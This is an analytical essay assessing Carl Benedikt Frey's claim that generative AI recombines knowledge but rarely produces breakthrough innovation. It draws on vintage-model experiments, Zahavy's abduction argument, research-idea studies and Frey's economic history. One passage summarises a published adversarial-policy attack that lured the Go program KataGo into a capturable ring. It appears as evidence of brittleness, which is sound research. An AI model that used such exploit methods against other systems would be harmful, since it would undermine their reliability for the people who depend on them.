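# Carl Benedikt Frey on whether generative AI can produce breakthrough innovation

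## What Frey says generative AI can and cannot invent

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist and economic historian at the University of Oxford, argues that generative AI (AI trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, code, images or other content) reworks existing knowledge well but is unlikely to make the conceptual leaps behind major inventions. Frey is associate professor of AI and work at Oxford and directs the Future of Work programme at the Oxford Martin School. He became widely known in 2013, when he and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that computers could in principle take over about 47 per cent of jobs in the United States. His book *How Progress Ends* (2025) is a history of why technological progress stalls.

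Recombination means making something new by joining existing ideas or techniques. Breakthrough innovation means a discovery or invention that opens a new line of work or a new industry, rather than improving an existing one. DLD News reported that Frey, speaking at the DLD conference in Munich in early 2025, contrasted the automatic elevator, which only eliminated elevator operators, with the telescope, which opened new horizons to science. A single invention can be both a recombination and a breakthrough, because the first term describes how someone arrives at an idea and the second describes what the idea leads to. This overlap causes much of the difficulty in pinning down Frey's position.

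### How a language model learns

Developers first train a large language model (LLM), a type of generative model, to predict text. They feed it passages from a very large collection of writing, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

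That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the writing. If nine in ten comparable passages continue one way and one in ten another, the best-scoring model gives the common continuation a probability of about 0.9 and the rare one about 0.1. This is the simplest mechanism behind what Frey calls the "statistical consensus", the view that prevails in the training data.

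Developers often train the model further using feedback on its answers. People may rate the answers, or a program may check whether code runs or a calculation is correct. The model is then scored on this feedback instead of on how closely its output resembles existing text. Frey's remarks about consensus concern the training text, and he says much less about the feedback.

### From creative work to conceptual leaps

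Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, named three engineering bottlenecks that would hold back automation: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They followed the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden in defining creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are novel and valuable. One way to do this, they wrote, is by "making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas" (recombination), which requires a rich store of knowledge.

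Frey and Osborne thought the hard part of automating creativity was finding combinations of ideas that made sense, rather than producing novelty. Software could already produce novelty. AARON had made thousands of line drawings, and David Cope's EMI composed music reminiscent of particular composers. But a program that could make a subtle joke would need knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to score subtlety. More generally, programmers would have to state human creative values clearly enough to encode them, although those values change over time and differ between cultures. Frey and Osborne therefore thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the following decades.

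LLMs removed much of that obstacle, since they draw on a vast store of knowledge and often pick combinations that make sense even though no one has written down the criteria. Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, acknowledged "meaningful progress" and conceded that a machine might now write your love letters. They then restated the problem of values as a problem of goals. They argued that AI does well when it has clear data and a clear goal, such as a high score in a video game or similarity to the language of Shakespeare, but that someone trying to make something genuinely new has no such goal. "For what should you optimise?" they asked, and they argued that much of human creativity lies in answering that question.

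The same opinion piece contains an early version of the consensus argument. Frey and Osborne wrote that because LLMs train on large parts of the internet, their output tends to match its average portions and not its extraordinary ones. This is shaky as a claim about quality, because a model that predicts text well has to predict good writing as well as bad, and feedback then pushes it towards the answers that score best. Frey and Osborne expected the limits on creative automation to hold unless there was a major breakthrough. They noted that developers had already used much of the internet, that many people expected progress in chips to slow around 2025, and that the energy bill was large. All three reasons concern how hard it is to make the same kind of model bigger. They did say that AI needed to learn from smaller, expert-made data sets, but they didn't specify what would count as a "major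 breakthrough", so it is hard to judge later progress against their forecast.

By December 2024 Frey was explaining the difficulty differently. In the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *AI* (2024), a preview of his March 2025 talk in Switzerland, he called generative systems "good at remixing and rehashing existing music or text". His counterexample was *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as a work of art. Frey said Duchamp did not get the idea by analysing a data set of impressionist paintings. He made the point more generally in SuperDataScience's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work*, a podcast episode of 23 September 2025. He said that an algorithm trained on impressionist paintings will produce something fairly close to impressionism, and "you're not going to get to conceptual art that way."

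In 2013, Frey described novelty as easy for machines to produce and value as hard. By 2025, he held that machines could not produce one kind of novelty, such as a new school of art rather than another painting.

The example is memorable, but I doubt it can carry that much weight.

A model trained only on impressionist paintings lacks the other things Duchamp knew about, from plumbing fixtures to the customs of exhibitions. A painter who had seen only Monet would also struggle to come up with *Fountain*. Commercial models, however, train on material from nearly every field. *Fountain* also fits the 2013 account of creativity rather well, since it combines two familiar things, a urinal and an art exhibition, in an unfamiliar way. It became a breakthrough because artists and critics came to accept it as art. On that reading, the hard part is judging which strange combination is worth pursuing,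 which is close to the difficulty Frey and Osborne had originally identified.

### How firmly he holds it

In 2025, Frey made three claims about what generative AI can invent, and he is more confident in some than in others. In one, he concedes that LLMs "do recombination very well", as he told SuperDataScience, and that some of the results are arguably new. He said he would call a lot of what AI does creative, but he was less impressed by its imitations of Shakespeare, which it can write only because Shakespeare wrote first. The concession is large because, if most inventions combine existing ideas, AI can play a part in most of them, and Frey has to base his case on the others.

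In *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle*, an article for the *Financial Times*, Frey (2025) wrote that "large language models gravitate towards the statistical consensus". He argued that a model trained before Galileo would have repeated that the universe turns around the earth, and that one trained on nineteenth-century texts would have declared human flight impossible. Frey reported no test of either thought experiment. A tendency towards the common view does not prove him right, because a model can still produce a rare continuation with a probability of 0.1. Jon Krohn, the podcast's host, attributed a stronger phrase to him, "engines of statistical consensus", which Frey neither repeated nor disowned in his reply.

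Frey claims that discovery at the frontier is still done by humans. In the *Financial Times*, he supported this with a review in *Nature*, which by his account found that LLMs lightened routine scientific chores while people still supplied the decisive insights. That evidence concerns the models of the time and becomes less relevant as models improve. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across the full range of cognitive tasks) may require "several more innovations". This bears less directly on Frey's claim, since a system could make discoveries in one field without matching people in all the others.

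On the podcast he was even more cautious, saying that humans were safe at the frontier "for now at least" and that he was open to the possibility that this could change. He pointed out that he is not a computer scientist and that the path forward was unclear to him. He also said he was "thoroughly impressed" by recent progress and thought the latest models were probably better teachers than he was. In *AI Bust*, a video interview from Info-Tech Research Group, he denied being sceptical about the technology's potential. He said that AI struggles with novel situations now and "possibly for many years to come", but he found it reasonable to think that AI might greatly speed up medical discovery, though he called that an open question.

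The argument that discovery will stay human needs two premises besides the claim that LLMs lean towards consensus. The first is that breakthroughs must contradict the prevailing view, though many may only combine parts of it that nobody had combined before. The second is that training by feedback cannot move a model away from the view that prevails in the texts it was trained on. Frey supports the first with the examples of Galileo and the Wright brothers, but he offers no comparable argument for the second.

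### Waiting for a separate condenser

How long "for now" lasts depends on what AI researchers do next, and Frey is definite that larger models of the present kind will not be enough. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in 2025, he said that developers had scaled LLMs 10,000-fold without significant improvement on key reasoning tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that checks whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He credited some later improvement to innovations such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, rather than to size. His remarks describe the models of 2025, not those of late 2026.

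Frey told the World Economic Forum at its January 2026 Davos meeting that the "era of scaling" was coming to an end and that the field needed "more new ideas". The edited version, the Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity*, has the milder "gradually coming to an end". Frey would not say what comes next. It might be smaller language models, symbolic AI (programs that work with explicit rules and symbols), a fusion of symbolic AI with LLMs, or something else, so he wanted different players to make different bets.

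Frey usually compares AI with the steam engine. Early engines wasted so much energy that their owners used them mainly to drain coal mines, where fuel was at hand. Cold water condensed the steam inside the main cylinder, which then had to be reheated for every stroke. James Watt's separate condenser moved this step into a second vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. In Frey's account, steam power took off after that, with other engineers adapting it further for ships and railways. He says AI still lacks an equivalent of the condenser. People learn from a few examples, using far less energy and data than a model does, and they cope better when circumstances change. He illustrates this last point with amateurs who beat top programs at the board game Go.

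This comparison is about AI as an invention and offers little evidence about whether AI can invent. An inefficient machine can still produce something new if someone pays to run it. Watt's condenser also blurs the line between improvement and breakthrough, because it opened new industries by making an existing machine cheaper to run.

### The argument in 2026

In two 2026 essays, Frey put less weight on what AI can think of and more on what has to happen afterwards. In the first, which the Taipei Times (2026) printed in March, he disputed the idea, dating back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, that an ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Frey assumed "for the sake of argument" that future systems could go far beyond today's models and generate genuinely novel solutions, but argued that discovery would still be limited by its weakest step.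 A promising drug has to pass clinical trials, win regulatory approval and be manufactured at scale. Much of the necessary know-how is also unwritten. Foreign delegations, for example, travelled to Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint showed how Ford organised production.

In the later essay, *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, May 2026), Frey wrote that AI often performs cognitive work such as writing and coding "quite well". He said the bottleneck is the time and expertise people need to check the output.

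Frey can assume something for the sake of argument without believing it, and neither essay withdraws what he had said about consensus. But his point about weak links would hold even if LLMs could make conceptual leaps, because it concerns turning an idea into a working product. It applies strongly to medicine and manufacturing, but much less to pure mathematics, where a correct proof needs no factory or regulator and a computer can do some of the checking. AI has also advanced most conspicuously in mathematics since Frey wrote. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) lists a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among the recent AI results. No comment by Frey on the results of autumn 2026 has come to light. MoneyWeek published an interview with him on 22 November, *Carl Benedikt Frey* (Partridge, 2026), and presented it as an explanation of why new technology does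 not necessarily boost productivity.

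## Whether a model trained on past texts can depart from them

Frey's central argument is that an LLM trained before a breakthrough would reject it, because the model's answers reflect the texts it learned from and most of those texts would contradict the breakthrough. He illustrates this with thought experiments about Galileo and human flight. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) set the first in 1633 and wrote that the model "would steadfastly uphold Earth as the universe's center". At the DLD conference, he added that the model in the flight example would have relied on the evidence that no bird heavier than 30 pounds can get off the ground.

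### Galileo, the Wright brothers and data-belief asymmetry

Frey told SuperDataScience that the flight case came from "two of my Oxford colleagues", whom he did not name. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, management scholars with posts at Oxford, had set out both cases, including the year 1633, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024).

Felin and Holweg imagined asking an LLM trained on everything published up to 1633 about Galileo's view that the earth moves around the sun. They argued that the model would call Galileo delusional, because centuries of writing on earth-centred astronomy would outweigh the few works that supported his view. They thought it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose astrological writings were popular with educated readers. In their view, an LLM can judge whether a claim is true only by how often people have written it.

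For flight, they drew on a real debate. The scientist Joseph LeConte argued in 1888 that people could not fly because no bird above 50 pounds can. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air machines impossible. Samuel Langley's attempt failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Anyone who based their beliefs on the evidence at the time would have expected the Wrights to fail.

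Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the evidence for it a "data-belief asymmetry". They think discovery depends on such beliefs because a person who holds one goes looking for the missing evidence, whereas psychologists usually treat them as a bias. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter of 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother studied why earlier machines had failed and divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. They later built a wind tunnel, tested wing shapes in it and found that some of the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal's lift figures were too high.

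This describes the Wrights well, but it gives no way to tell beforehand whether a belief is ahead of its time or delusional, which Felin and Holweg admit is hard. They also admit that they chose the flight example opportunistically, and they allow that future AI might reproduce the reasoning they attribute only to people. Frey's retellings leave out the wind tunnel, which matters more to the original argument than the birds do.

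### What the old texts contained

The claim that existing texts dismissed human flight is only partly true. The Wrights asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts, and they studied the aircraft of George Cayley, Alphonse Pénaud and Octave Chanute as well as Lilienthal's data. A model trained on everything written by 1900 would have had much of this material too, along with the verdicts of Kelvin and LeConte. Its answer would depend on the question. If asked to forecast whether humans would ever fly, it would tend to follow the majority view, but it would draw on quite different texts if asked why Lilienthal's gliders crashed.

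On the podcast, Frey set a harder test, saying no such model would have given us "a blueprint for what the Wright brothers achieved". The Wrights had no blueprint in 1900 either, and they developed one by testing wings.

The Galileo case has a similar weakness, because the evidence available by 1633 favoured an earth-centred system less heavily than the texts did. Galileo had by then published his telescope observations of the phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's ancient earth-centred system could not explain, though Brahe's newer one could.

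Most people of the time would also have failed these tests. A commentary from the Vatican Observatory compares the verdict of Felin and Holweg's imaginary model to the Inquisition's finding that heliocentrism was "foolish and absurd in philosophy". In 1903 the *New York Times* guessed that powered flight would take between one and ten million years. A test that Kelvin failed cannot distinguish machines from people in general, though it might distinguish them from rare dissenters. Frey's argument still has some force, because a society of millions needs only one pair of dissenters like the Wright brothers, whereas a million copies of one model share the same tendencies.

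### Rare answers and how to choose among them

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, ran a small version of the Galileo case. He trained a 110-million-parameter model on 2,851 general documents, after filtering out passages about Copernicus, the earth's orbit and related ideas. He then trained it further on pre-Copernican astronomy, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*. Each version completed 1,680 sentences, many of them about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and another AI model labelled the completions.

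The share of completions that mentioned a moving earth fell from 8.3 per cent before the astronomy training to 5.7 per cent afterwards, and the share that were clearly earth-centred fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. The model did not uphold any view consistently or reach a new theory. About 94 per cent of its output was only partly coherent, and one assertion that "the whole earth moves on its axis" came in a muddled passage about Saturn. The filter may also have missed traces of modern astronomy, since the general documents included books written long after Copernicus.

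Rare answers start to matter as models get bigger and write more coherently. If a model gives an unorthodox answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and 300 tries, that is about 95 per cent. A user can also ask for the minority view, which makes the model likely to give it. The pull towards consensus therefore affects what a model writes by default much more than what it can write.

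*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues for a stricter limit, that a model's knowledge is "strictly confined" within the boundary of its dated training data. But a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of tokens, so this boundary does not limit what the model can write. The argument works better for knowledge, because a model can write a true sentence without any grounds for believing it.

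*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) expresses this difficulty mathematically with the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule for guessing how much a sample has missed. If a sample of *N* statements contains *N*₁ facts that appear exactly once, the chance that the next statement is a fact absent from the sample is about *N*₁/*N*. Discoveries are absent from the training data by definition, so they must come from this unseen portion, but so must many false inventions. The paper concludes that its frontier of promising conjectures does not fully separate the two. Felin and Holweg had raised the same problem using the examples of Galileo and Brahe.

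Feedback training can use a check from outside the texts, such as running code or verifying a calculation, and reward any answer that passes, however uncommon it is. An unusual answer that passes becomes more likely next time. The model must first produce that answer by chance, so an idea with almost no starting probability may never be rewarded. Even so, this kind of training is the best reply to the claim that a model's answers reflect its data, because it changes what the model learns from. In mathematics, AI systems have already produced proofs that went against what experts expected.

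The Wrights' wind tunnel was an outside check of this sort, and AI systems increasingly have their own. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes laboratories in which AI designs experiments and robots carry them out. The historian Mark Humphries reported in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model could research open historical problems from start to finish, including forming hypotheses. Frey's imaginary LLM of 1900 does not represent such systems well, because it answers from memory and never tests anything.

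### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis proposed an experiment with a real model instead of imaginary ones. Developers would train an LLM on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026), drawing on an article in *Nature*, described two attempts to build vintage models, language models trained only on texts from before a chosen date.

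Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He even supplied the thought experiment about a person in a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

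Even the near miss is hard to interpret. Particle theories of light go back to Newton, so the old texts contained them. Later material had also leaked into the training data. According to the page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the standard 22-billion-token version "includes some post-1900 data". Hla made a stricter version without it. He also made Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, which has a later cutoff and about 40 billion tokens.

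The larger attempt is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English written before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggested testing whether it could arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they reported no results. They also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

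Levine and colleagues also showed talkie a few examples of computer programs, which could not have appeared in its pre-1931 training texts, and asked it to write new ones. It managed some one-line programs and small edits of the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This does depart from the texts it was trained on, but only very slightly.

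Talkie also contains information from after its cutoff date, including the existence of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its conversational training used modern Claude models, which introduced modern habits, and after that stage an earlier version responded in bullet-point lists. Scanning errors also slow learning. In one comparison, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

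Leakage of later text into the training data can at least be measured. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests vintage models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff shows that there was leakage.

Size is the bigger problem. Felin and Holweg put the training data of leading models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens, some 50 times as much as talkie's and nearly 600 times as much as Hla's. Modern models of a few billion parameters don't discover new physics either, so failure at this scale is almost no evidence about the effect of the cutoff. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in summer 2026. They estimated that they could gather enough old text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, which would still be far behind current frontier models.

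A large model could also fail because it lacks facts. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Archimedes, who missed relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments on the speed of light, not because he lacked intelligence.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another kind of test, in which AI systems look for the hidden laws of artificial worlds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach. Full-size models can attempt such tests because nobody has written down answers that they could have learned in training. If AI succeeded on these tests but still found nothing comparable in real physics, part of the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complex or impossible to test.

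### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind offers a stronger reason for doubt than a bias towards consensus. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction works out a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and invents an explanation for it. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produces new axioms.

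Zahavy uses general relativity as his example because so little data pointed to it. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to acceleration and its response to gravity matched to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating a physical experience, which a model trained on text cannot do.

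Two experiments lend this some support. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. Science and Technology Daily reported that the model produced a different, faulty law of gravity for each system. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to identify the reinterpretation in pairs of rival scientific explanations. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names present and 48 per cent with them disguised, where guessing would give 50. The difference seems partly to reflect memory of famous episodes. Ordinary meaningful words must also have helped, because two of the five episodes were invented and the model could not have remembered them, yet it scored 83 per cent on those with the original names and 25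 per cent without.

Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and could catch the kind of error that delayed Einstein for two years. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He also expects a remedy from "world models", which simulate surroundings that an AI system can act in, so his claim applies to today's text-trained models, not all future AI.

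His concession also weakens the 1911 test. Einstein had his idea about falling in 1907, so a collection of texts up to 1911 would already contain it. A model that passed the test might have shown only the deductive skill that Zahavy already grants that models have.

The argument that such models are structurally incapable of breakthroughs has gaps. Zahavy offers one historical episode, but many breakthroughs began with data that did not fit existing theory. Even in this episode there was a theoretical clue, because Newton's gravity conflicted with newer theories of electromagnetic fields, and Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find that contradiction in the literature. *The Socratic PAUSE* uses the same sketch by Einstein as Zahavy but argues that AI now contributes at every step, including the jump. Contributing to the jump is less than making it alone, but it is hard to reconcile with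 the claim that AI is structurally incapable of it.

### Frey's Go example

Frey's other evidence comes from the board game Go. Top programs have been stronger than any human since 2016, yet amateurs later beat them. Frey told the World Economic Forum that the amateurs won by using positions the programs "would not have encountered in training", and he concluded that superhuman skill may be lost when circumstances change.

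The amateurs' success against a superhuman Go program shows that such a program can be brittle, but a machine found the winning strategy and a person copied it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by playing it repeatedly. The second program learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the method and won with it unaided.

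In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from records of human games, and it estimated the chance of a person choosing this one at about one in ten thousand. It chose the move because further training against itself and a search through possible continuations suggested that it would help to win. AlphaGo began by imitating people and then departed from their consensus, which should not happen if Frey's argument is right. But it had unusual help, because the rules of Go never change and they determine who won. Zahavy distinguishes this from Einstein's work, which required inventing new rules.

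### What happens when people carry out AI ideas

A pair of studies directly tested LLM ideas in research, which is messier than Go. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated human and LLM ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the LLM's ideas more novel than the human ones, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

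In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. Once reviewers saw the finished projects, their scores for the LLM's ideas fell more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the LLM's early lead disappeared. These were ordinary research projects using a 2024 model, so they don't show whether AI can make a breakthrough. But they suggest that the model could produce unfamiliar ideas more easily than it could predict which of them would work.

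## Exploration, collaboration and breakthroughs in Frey's research

Frey's doubts about AI and invention also come from economic history. His *How Progress Ends* (2025) covers a thousand years of that history and splits technological progress into two phases. Exploration means trying new and uncertain ideas or technologies, and it works best where many independent backers can make different bets. Exploitation means refining, scaling and cutting the cost of what already works, and it favours hierarchy and size. Frey argues that progress stalls when a country enters one phase with institutions that suit the other.

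In McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, an interview about the book, he compared exploration to the early stage of his own writing, when he reads, talks to people and discards most of his ideas. Scaling is different because a factory gets little done if everyone on the floor questions every procedure, although it produces nothing new if nobody does.

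### The Soviet engineer and Google

Frey's favourite contrast is between Soviet and American funding for untested ideas. A Soviet aircraft engineer, he told SuperDataScience, could ask the Red Army for money. If the army declined, the engineer had perhaps one to three other places to try before the idea was abandoned. Bessemer Ventures turned down Google's founders in 1999, when other search engines were well established, but Sequoia and others funded the company, which was the only way to find out whether it would succeed.

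Finding a backer for an odd idea follows the same arithmetic as drawing a rare answer from a language model by asking repeatedly. If each backer independently accepts the idea with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one says yes is about 14 per cent with three backers and about 95 per cent with sixty. But people have a consensus too, and a decentralised system only helps if some of its members depart from it. Sixty investors who all follow the same fashion are little better than one. Frey's own example of Katalin Karikó illustrates this. She laid the foundations for the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 while working in the United States, which has many universities and sources of funding, yet she struggled for decades to get money and her faculty denied her tenure.

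The contrast is weak evidence because it compares an imaginary failure with one of the most famous successes in business. Frey's national histories are stronger evidence. The Soviet Union grew quickly for several decades by mobilising resources for industries such as steel, then collapsed as the computer revolution took off. Frey points out that its geography had not changed and that its institutions had, if anything, become more open under Gorbachev, so neither can explain both the growth and the collapse. He thinks the explanation lies in how the Soviet system interacted with a new technology that it could not explore.

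Japan followed a milder version of this path. By 1980, Frey writes, its car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of its research and development went into improving processes. Japan then missed the shift to software. In the United States, antitrust action led IBM to sell software separately from hardware and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, which left room for new firms to build on the early internet.

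These cases fit the scheme well, but Frey chose them knowing how they ended. The scheme also provides no clear way to recognize a shift from one phase to the other as it happens.

### Where AI fits in the scheme

Frey classes most current uses of AI as exploitation. The gains from automation are limited. If a task makes up 10 per cent of a firm's costs, automating it completely can save no more than 10 per cent. He often says that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles, but no antibiotics, aircraft or computers. By his account, growth in Britain only took off with the railways, after about seventy years in which most new technology went into mechanising textiles. The car later created industries ranging from machine tools to mass tourism. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he sees AI as a continuation of the computer revolution,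 which created new industries on a much smaller scale than the car did.

The size of the firms using AI matters for innovation. In ICAEW's *Is AI the cure for economic stagnation?* (2025), Frey argued that large firms tend to invest in automation and cheaper processes because they already have scale, while small firms are more likely to invest in new products. He therefore worries about market concentration. In September 2025 he said Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI held about 70 per cent of the commercial LLM market, and Nvidia about 92 per cent of the market for specialised chips.

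One of his examples is Google, whose researchers developed the transformer, the design behind modern LLMs. OpenAI was first to launch the kind of generative AI that grew out of it, and Frey suggests that Google held back "perhaps" for fear of undermining its advertising business. The example supports his view that incumbents are slow to sell products that might hurt their existing business, but it also shows that an incumbent can make the breakthrough.

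None of this sets a limit on what a model can do. A firm could use a model capable of conceptual leaps only to cut costs, and a start-up could build a new industry on a model that merely recombines existing ideas. AI might even help exploration by making it cheaper, since, as Frey said at DLD, it can give anyone research assistants in their pocket. But he replies that the cloud also made it far cheaper to start a company, and he told the World Economic Forum that fewer new firms have nevertheless been entering the market in both the United States and China.

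### The remote collaboration study

Frey also thinks exploration depends on people meeting. He argues that Prohibition slowed American invention by closing the saloons where tinkerers traded ideas after work. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) tested a modern version of this claim in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, which *Nature* published in 2023. They used about 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They classed a team as onsite if all its members were in the same city and as remote otherwise.

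To pick out breakthroughs, they used the disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper or patent instead of its predecessors or together with them:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite only the references. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 60, 20 and 20, D is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, for work that only develops what came before, to 1, for work that eclipses it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which Watson also worked on, scores −0.017.

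Lin and colleagues counted any score above zero as disruptive. They compared same-city teams with teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. They first compared the two groups directly, then adjusted for field, period, team size, career age, mix of disciplines, how much the members' networks overlapped, and differences between individual authors.

| Share with D above zero | Same city | Over 600 km apart |
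|---|---|---|
| Papers, unadjusted | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, adjusted | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents, unadjusted | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, adjusted | 58.2% | 56.5% |

The adjustments remove about six-sevenths of the gap in both cases. The remaining gap is small, though statistically solid because the samples are huge. Lin and colleagues presented remote work as a possible explanation for why breakthroughs have become rarer even though researchers are more numerous and better connected. Their regressions suggest it can be only a minor part of the explanation. Other things being equal, papers published after 2000 were 7.6 percentage points less likely to score above zero than earlier ones, while remote papers were only 0.9 points less likely than onsite ones.

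The study is more informative about what people do in onsite and remote teams. Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements of who did what from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, and found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team. These scientists helped to conceive the research in 63 per cent of their onsite papers and 51 per cent of their remote ones. Adjusting for field, period and team size reduced the gap to about 5 percentage points. They helped with the writing in 60 per cent of their onsite papers and 49 per cent of their remote ones, and with experiments in 42 and 43 per cent respectively.

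Lin and colleagues summed this up as a shift from conceptual to technical work, but data analysis, which they class as technical, also fell, from 58 to 50 per cent. So the same people did less of almost everything in remote teams, and the fall was steepest for conceiving the research. Junior researchers seem to lose most. In onsite teams, the chance that two authors conceived the work together hardly depended on how much more cited one of them was. In remote teams it fell from 33 per cent for equally cited authors to 23 per cent for the most unequal pairs. (The study's own authors, two in Pittsburgh and one in Oxford, report that all three conceived it.)

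Frey and his colleagues attribute the pattern to tacit knowledge, arguing that early-stage ideas are hard to put into words, so people develop them better face to face. The finding is about human teams, and the citation data do not directly measure the proposed mechanism. It can be applied to AI only by analogy. The internet multiplied the ideas people could combine without making them better at fusing those ideas, and AI might do the same. But comparing researchers in one city with researchers split between two cannot show whether an AI system can fuse ideas itself.

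### What the disruption index misses

The index is useful because anyone can compute it for millions of papers without asking experts to judge each one. It also passes some checks. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) cites earlier work showing that Nobel-winning papers average among the most disruptive 2 per cent, while review articles score near the bottom.

But the score also depends on citation habits. Take the paper with a score of 0.4 and suppose that 20 of the 60 authors who cited it but none of its references had added one of those references out of politeness. Then *a* is 40, *b* is 40 and D drops to zero, although the discovery is the same. Reference lists that grow longer over the years can therefore look like a decline in breakthroughs. Small citation counts can inflate the score, since an obscure paper with a single citation scores a perfect 1 if nobody cites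 its references.

Most scores are also very close to zero. The average in Chen and colleagues' data is 0.003, and a score of −0.017 put the genome paper in the bottom 6 per cent of Lin and colleagues' sample. A cut-off at zero therefore separates many papers that barely differ. It is also a generous definition of a breakthrough, since more than half of all patents pass it. Lin and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of papers that introduced a new scientific concept. That share was also higher for onsite teams, at 0.40 per cent compared with 0.32 per cent for remote ones.

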